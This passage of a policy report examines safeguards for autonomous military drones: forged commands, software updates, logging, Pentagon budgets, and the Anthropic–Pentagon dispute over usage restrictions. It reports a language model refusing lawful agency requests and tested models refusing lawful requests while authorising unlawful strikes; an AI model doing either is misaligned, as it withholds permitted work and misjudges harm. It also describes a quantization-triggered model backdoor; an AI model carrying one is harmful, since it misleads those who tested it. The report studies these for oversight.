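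An enemy will create such conditions on purpose, with decoys, camouflage nets and smoke. The software CSIS describes is designed to spot decoys and camouflage that fool people, though the published summary gives no error rates for this. Deception could do more lasting harm to a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that an adversary can distort what such a system observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts. For example, if the enemy repeatedly moved ammunition in tractors, the drone might learn to attack tractors.

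### Forged commands and captured drones

The standard defence against forged abort commands is a secret key shared by the operator's console and the drone. The console uses the key to calculate a short code from the command and attaches it to the message. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. Each message also carries a higher number than the last, so that the enemy cannot record an abort command and replay it later.

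Authenticating commands with secret keys stops an enemy from forging them but not from jamming them. If 100 drones share one key, capturing one drone could let the enemy send commands to the other 99. To prevent this, designers can give each drone its own key or use digital signatures, where the drone holds a key that can check commands but not create them. A typical 64-byte signature would add about 0.05 seconds of transmission time at 10 kilobits per second.

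Designers might reasonably require less proof for an abort than for a new target, because a forged abort wastes a drone, while a forged target could kill the squad. For example, the drone could accept an abort from any of the squad's radios but a new target only from the operator's console.

Captured drones also reveal how their software works. The Russian modules were not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored maps and target list. If the squad's drone were equally open, the enemy could find its certainty threshold, its list of protected sites and the distance from a person at which it breaks off. They could then park their carriers just inside that distance, or remove the protective rules and fly the drone back. Encryption makes the settings harder to read. A start-up check that runs only software signed by the drone's owner makes the rules harder to remove, though an enemy with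 enough time could replace the whole computer.

### Updates that outdate the tests

A signature on a software update proves who sent it, but not that anyone tested it. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight, according to Hindustan Times. That lets the Air Force load new tactics without changing the aircraft, but it multiplies the combinations to test. Three versions of perception software, two of mission software and two sets of rules make 12 combinations, and tests on one may not apply to the other 11.

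According to Small Wars Journal, armed forces designed for equipment that stays the same when they set up their process for writing weapon rules, buying weapons and maintaining them. A software update a week after delivery can greatly expand what a weapon can do. Directive 3000.09 calls for another review after a substantial change, but somebody has to notice that the change is substantial.

A model needs new tests after it is compressed, though compression is easy to mistake for packaging. Compression can even trigger a hidden attack. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once it is compressed by quantization. An army that tested only the full model before compressing it for the drone would miss this. One solution is for the test centre to hold the signing key and sign only the exact compressed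 file that passed, though this slows urgent updates.

### Records for investigators

Half an hour of flight video at 2 megabits per second takes up 450 megabytes, which fits on a memory card. But an attack drone destroys the card when it hits its target. Small Wars Journal warns that drones flying with little or no link may leave few operator logs or video feeds behind, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine drone computers partly because some of the drones had failed to explode.

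The squad's drone could send a short record before it commits to an attack. The software version, position, time, certainty score and result of each rule would fit into about 200 bytes, which take 0.16 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second. A small cropped image of the target would take another 8 seconds, so the drone might have to send a coarser image on a bad link. If the drone has no link at all, it could drop a small recorder before it dives, but somebody would have to find the recorder.

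Encryption makes this harder for outsiders. If the Russian modules had been encrypted, Ukraine might never have read the target list. An army that encrypts its drones can still read their logs, but outside investigators depend on the army to hand them over. As a partial solution, the army could give an independent body a digital fingerprint of each log soon after the flight. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it would show if anyone later changed them.

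### What the engineering responses cost

Engineers can restore the link or make the drone depend on it less.

| Response | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard fallback limits | Area, time and break-off rules without a link | Nobody can judge an unforeseen situation |
| Relay drones | Human approval and abort | More aircraft, and radio signals that reveal them |
| Fibre-optic control | Human approval, abort and records | Weight, limited range, and a cable that can snag |
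| Smaller dedicated models | Computing time for the monitor and log | Blindness to anything outside their training |
| Several kinds of sensor | Detection of people, and checks on faulty readings | Weight, power and money |

Onboard limits are the cheapest because they need little computing, and they work even if everything else on the list fails.

Onboard guidance to a target that a person has picked is cheap too. The Decoder reports a price of $50 to $100 for one Ukrainian company's module, while Hindustan Times reports prices from $150, or 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of a drone. According to CSIS, such guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, misses fall from almost six per hit to one for every three hits. Fewer stray drones should mean fewer accidental deaths, which is an ethical argument for the technology. However, the hit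 rates come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and a drone that has lost its link still cannot receive an abort command.

A relay reduces the effect of jamming by bringing a transmitter closer to the receiver. When the squad's drone is 100 metres from the jammer, a relay 300 metres from the drone cuts the ratio of noise to signal from 361 to 9. But every link in a chain can fail. If three links each work 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 73 per cent of the time. A second, independent chain would raise that to 93 per cent at twice the cost. Since 2025, Russia has been using networks of drones that relay each other's signals, according to Hindustan Times.

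Dedicated models save the most computing power. Hindustan Times describes a classifier trained to recognise a single class of object as Russia's cheap route to autonomy. Such software can run on a consumer board, but a model trained only on propane tanks cannot recognise a person standing next to one. A small second model that detects only people would fill that gap, and designers should cut other features first.

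Combining several kinds of sensor helps only if they fail for different reasons. In smoke, a thermal camera and an ordinary one can each detect what the other misses, while two ordinary cameras will fail together. Somebody also has to decide what the drone does when its sensors give conflicting readings. Holding fire whenever either sensor detects a person is the cautious choice, but then a false alarm from either one will stop the drone from firing.

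Only fibre-optic control gives the operator both a clear picture and a dependable abort. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable can break on a tree or a fence, so the drone still needs fallback limits. Longer spools weigh more, but the squad would need only a short one at two kilometres, so fibre is the best choice for the strike beside the farmhouse if the drone can carry the spool.

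## Who funds and buys these safeguards

A spool of fibre-optic cable gives the squad's operator a dependable way to abort, but somebody has to pay for it. Monitors, test scenarios and time for human review also cost money, which could be spent on more drones instead.

### What the budgets contain

The entire budget of ASIMOV, DARPA's programme for measuring ethical readiness, concerns ethics. DARPA asked Congress for $22 million for it, up from $5 million a year earlier, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024). The New Republic lists the $5 million for 2024 and the $22 million for 2025. Both figures are requests, and Congress can grant more or less. No yearly figure was available for In the Moment, DARPA's programme for matching machines to human judgement, so the total for the two programmes is unknown.

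In the same budget, DARPA asked for $13.8 million for REMA, a project to let ordinary remotely piloted drones act on their own. Ethics funding compares fairly well with that request, but much less well with what the rest of the Pentagon wants to spend.

| Request | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV, 2025 | $22 million | Benchmarks and simulators for ethical readiness |
| Autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, with related technology |
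| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 | $54.6 billion | The Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare |
| "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", 2027 | $102.5 billion | One part of a $350 billion request, covering autonomy and other new technology |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The 2026 figure comes from Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, which reports that the Pentagon had never before given autonomy its own budget category. The figure overstates spending on autonomy because the $9.4 billion for aircraft includes drones that a person flies by remote control. Ground systems account for only $210 million.

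The Institute for Policy Studies, a critic of these weapons, breaks the warfare group's request into $53.6 billion of mandatory and $1 billion of discretionary money. The group had $225.9 million in 2026, so its budget would grow more than 240-fold. The mandatory money is less certain because it comes through a separate law rather than the annual defence appropriations. Much of it is probably also counted in the $102.5 billion in the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*.

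For every dollar requested for ASIMOV, the Pentagon requested about $600 for autonomous systems in 2026 and about $2,500 for the warfare group in 2027. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the neglect. A benchmark is mostly software and costs far less than a fleet, and weapons programmes pay for their own safety engineers, lawyers and trials from budgets that do not list them separately. Still, 1 per cent of the warfare group's $54.6 billion request would be about 25 times what DARPA requested for ASIMOV. It matters more whether the group will run a benchmark like ASIMOV's on the drones it buys.

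Some supporters of the technology also worry about how fast funding is increasing. Defense One (2026) cites a commentary predicting that the military will waste much of the money unless it first works out how operators will buy, train on, use and maintain autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief reports that Joni Ernst, the Republican senator who chairs the relevant subcommittee, told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions "at a pace that DoD directive 3000.09 was not designed to contemplate".

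### University awards and a European condition

Some university awards are entirely about ethics. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes one, the multiyear ASIMOV contract for Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales in Australia. Others are much broader, such as the Army Research Laboratory's 2021 agreement with the University of Maryland, which is worth up to $68 million and covers AI and autonomy in general, with safety as one of several aims. Part of that sum, but not all of it, should count as money for safeguards, since a better way for one person to direct several robots may also make the robots easier to stop.

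The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people as targets, with an exception for defensive countermeasures and early warning. The condition costs almost nothing and applies to every project, including those with no ethicist on the team. But because it requires only the "possibility" of control, a drone with an abort button that no operator could press in time might still qualify for funding. The condition also does not bind European armies when they spend their own money.

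### Why prototypes stall

People in defence call the gap between a successful prototype and a bulk purchase the "valley of death". Suppose a university builds a small monitor chip that keeps the squad's drone inside its assigned area. The trials go well and the grant ends. The agency that paid for the research controls none of the steps required before any squad can have the chip. An officer has to write it into a requirement, the formal statement of what new equipment must do. A budget office has to set money aside, usually about two years ahead. Then a programme manager has to put the chip into a contract, and testers have to pass it.

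Safeguards are often left out of a system's requirements because nobody is responsible for including them. The officer who writes the requirements for a strike drone has to answer for its range, hit rate and price, and a monitor improves none of them. Four of the ten officials in the GAO's review said their project's requirements did not match the responsible-AI tenets.

A supplier who adds the monitor anyway will be at a disadvantage against competitors who leave it out. With $10 million, an army can buy 10,000 drones at $1,000 each. If the monitor adds $100 to the price, the army can buy only 9,090. The chip's weight also shortens the drone's range slightly, and integrating it may delay delivery by months. If the contract requires a monitor from every bidder, this disadvantage disappears, though the army still gets fewer drones.

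To require a safeguard, the buyer needs a standard that suppliers can price and testers can check. "The drone must behave ethically" is too vague for either. A usable standard might be "the drone must leave its area less than once in 10,000 flights, with 95 per cent confidence". By the formula for tests with no failures, showing this would take about 30,000 independent runs.

NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, could help here. It gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. But White House officials review the methods before publication, and the memorandum allows some to stay classified. Outside researchers could not check the classified methods, and a small supplier without security clearance could not design for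 them.

### The test office after the 2025 cuts

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials in which ordinary troops use new equipment under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes buying the equipment would judge the results and report them to both Congress and the defence secretary.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office had taken on work that the law did not require and that others in the department were already doing. The office still exists, and the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) has a separate section for operational test and evaluation. In December 2026 no reliable figure was available for the size of its staff or the number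 of weapons it still follows closely.

Operational testing continues despite the cut, because the services' own test organisations run most of the trials. The office gives a second opinion on whether a trial was realistic. For the squad's drone, it could ask why the range had no farmhouses, or why nobody jammed the link. With half the staff and the same workload, each person has half as much time for such questions. The workload will probably grow, given the plans for buying drones.

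### Project Agincourt and the new command

In a memo of 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to buy drones faster and prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review, a small Pentagon office for uncrewed systems leads the work under Owen West. It recommends how to divide money between the services, tests a new buying process and reports directly to senior leaders, but the services keep most of the funds and sign most of the contracts. The day after the memo, the Army's acting secretary ordered the creation of a single buying executive for autonomy. He also wants the Army to field autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "fires" (weapons such as artillery and missiles) faster, by fiscal year 2028.

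An executive in charge of all the Army's autonomous purchases could solve the ownership problem. That person could require the same monitor, log and abort channel on every drone, so suppliers would have to design them only once.

Whether buyers favour these safeguards will depend on what they measure. In an open letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, West and his deputy Max Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". If an exercise counts only hits, a drone that holds its fire beside an occupied farmhouse will lose to one that doesn't. If strikes on mannequins dressed as civilians and abort commands that fail to get through also count against a drone, the safeguard would improve its score. West and Strasiser also promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". That is a good rule, but combat performance is a poor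 measure of harm to civilians unless somebody investigates who was hit.

The National Law Review lists a single organisation, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these roles has advantages, since a unit that flies the drones every day will quickly learn what breaks and can tell the engineers the same week. But the unit that has to get drones into service by a deadline would also judge whether they are ready. A Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own authority over operational tests, though it is unclear whether that provision will become law. The independent test office would be the natural check on either body.

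Accounts also differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law, but according to the National Law Review the president can create one himself and notify Congress within 60 days. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation in any case. West and Strasiser plan to discuss those powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not act, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander, which would give senators at least one chance to ask who is responsible for checking the drones.

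### Ten-day reviews for counter-drone systems

On 28 September Hegseth also signed a memo to speed up approval of systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov describes its main changes:

- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, gets no extensive review.
- A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
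- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

The memo leaves the rules on using these systems unchanged. Under the memo, a purchase is a success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely.

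There is a strong case for fielding this kind of equipment quickly. Soldiers on a base under drone attack gain nothing from a fourth safety review that repeats the first three. Suppose a base expects an attack every 30 days, each attack kills one person on average, and a new system would prevent half of those deaths. Getting the system 60 days earlier then saves about one life. If the faster review adds a 2 per cent chance of missing a fault that would kill ten people, the expected loss is 0.2 lives, well below the one life saved.

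At a base that expects one such attack every five years, the same 60 days would save only about 0.02 lives, so the slower review would be better. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two bases is the reason to let commanders weigh delay case by case, and a reason to worry about setting one deadline for everybody.

Shared reviews depend on what counts as the same use. A gun that is safe in a desert may not be safe near a town, because bullets that miss a drone could hit people there. A software update may change what the gun recognises as a drone without anybody considering it a material change. Standard tests make sharing reviews safer, and the task force adopted some for counter-drone technology in March 2026.

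Requiring officials to explain a refusal is useful because it exposes those who block things out of habit. But as ExecutiveGov describes the memo, they don't have to sign a similar explanation for an approval. Approving is therefore easier for a tired reviewer on the ninth day, since a refusal brings questions from superiors. Requiring a signed explanation for both would remove that pressure and add very little time.

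None of this applies directly to the squad's strike drone. Counter-drone weapons mostly destroy machines, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts some defensive systems from its senior review. If the department extended ten-day legal reviews to weapons that attack vehicles beside farmhouses, lawyers would have the same ten days for the much harder job of assessing distinction and proportionality.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

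Buyers and suppliers can also disagree about whether a safeguard should exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, was one of four AI companies that signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department in July 2025. In negotiations, the department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's reason for excluding such weapons, which was that today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops and civilians.

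The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which the company called a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

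Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 to 1 |
| Law at issue | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
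| Free speech | The designation was unlawful retaliation | No violation |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. It ruled that it was, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

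Some of the evidence was weaker than it sounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

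Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before doing the required review, and that no developer can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

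The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Until the court acts, the designation stands and the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

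### Who should control a built-in restriction

The government argues that commanders, who answer to elected officials, should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a supplier should have no veto over a military operation. Anthropic argues that a developer knows where its model is unreliable and should be able to refuse uses it considers unsafe. Both are reasonable as general principles, and which is more convincing depends on how the restriction works.

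| Restriction | What happens during a mission | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the contract | Nothing, since the software still obeys | Both parties, by agreement |
| A refusal that the developer trained into the model | The model may refuse, rightly or wrongly | Whoever can retrain the model |
| Remote access for the supplier | The supplier could change the model or switch it off | The supplier |

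The government's case is strongest against remote access. If the squad depends on a model to identify who is in the farmyard, nobody in an office on another continent should be able to turn the model off. Trained refusals are also risky, though mostly because they are unpredictable. The tests of language models showed that a model can refuse lawful requests and still authorise unlawful strikes.

The case against a contract term is much weaker, because the software keeps working and a buyer who dislikes the term can refuse to sign and use another supplier. The Pentagon did this, and by 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Shutting Anthropic out of other contractors' work goes much further than declining its terms.

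However, the term would not have protected many civilians. The Pentagon could use a competitor's model for the same purpose, and on a classified network Anthropic might never learn of a breach. The exception for weapons would also have ruled out something the department says it does not do, so it would have mattered only if the department changed its mind, which is presumably why both sides cared about it. A law or a rule in Directive 3000.09 would bind every supplier and commander, and Congress can pass a law without needing anyone to agree to a contract.

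### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11 settles part of the argument in the government's favour by requiring agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This clearly rules out a supplier's remote off switch, but it is less clear whether it rules out trained refusals. A model that declines to plan an attack on a hospital is arguably just working as delivered, and the company no longer has any power over it. An agency could counter that the company prevented that use in advance by training the model to refuse. The memorandum's demand for "steerable" AI, whose internal behaviour people can shape to pursue given objectives, suggests a preference for models whose refusals the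 government can adjust itself.

The approval requirement should stop a supplier from changing a tested model without telling anyone, but it could also delay an urgent repair. If a supplier discovers that its software mistakes wheelchairs for gun mounts, it needs approval before sending a correction, and squads will keep using the faulty version until approval arrives.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as testing or operational need, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

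Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, but the clause requires a repeated pattern, and a company that asks for one limit in one negotiation has hardly shown one. The policies also call for reliable and controllable AI that operates within the law, so an agency could in principle use the clause to drop a supplier that keeps selling unreliable software, though it is doubtful that any will. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

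Suppliers may well respond by offering models with fewer restrictions, as the 17 former officials fear. The order to bring in models from several suppliers also encourages this, because it makes a company that insists on a limit easier to replace. But it also helps safety, since a force with three approved models can drop one that fails a test.

### Whether researchers should take military money

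Academics who build safeguards also get much of their money from the military. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those for AI researchers. They argue that calls for "basic research" still recruit academics into a war-fighting agenda, and that the label lets researchers avoid the moral questions an openly military project would raise.

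They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a call for research, a funder praises the progress of some military technology, admits that a problem remains and offers money to solve it. Funders therefore treat each problem as a reason to invest more, and hardly ever as a reason to stop. Research on ethical weapons could easily fit this pattern. If the remaining problem with autonomous weapons is that nobody can measure their ethics, a programme to measure those ethics makes the weapons look nearly ready.

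The criticism has limits. A call for proposals shows what a funder wanted, which may differ from what the researchers did or found. DARPA paid for the simulated trial in which a search drone was found unfit for use near bystanders. Armed forces are buying drones whether or not academics help, and if critical academics stay away, the military will take advice from suppliers and researchers with fewer doubts. According to The New Republic, the Pentagon offers philosophers far more than they usually earn. That money makes it possible to do the work but harder to criticise the client.

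Researchers have the least reason to take part when nobody has to act on the results, as with Arkin's ethical governor. A researcher considering such a contract could reasonably ask for the right to publish a failed test and for a buyer who has agreed in advance to use the results. ASIMOV's call for bids guaranteed neither. DARPA expected to control publication, and the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require buyers to run the benchmark.
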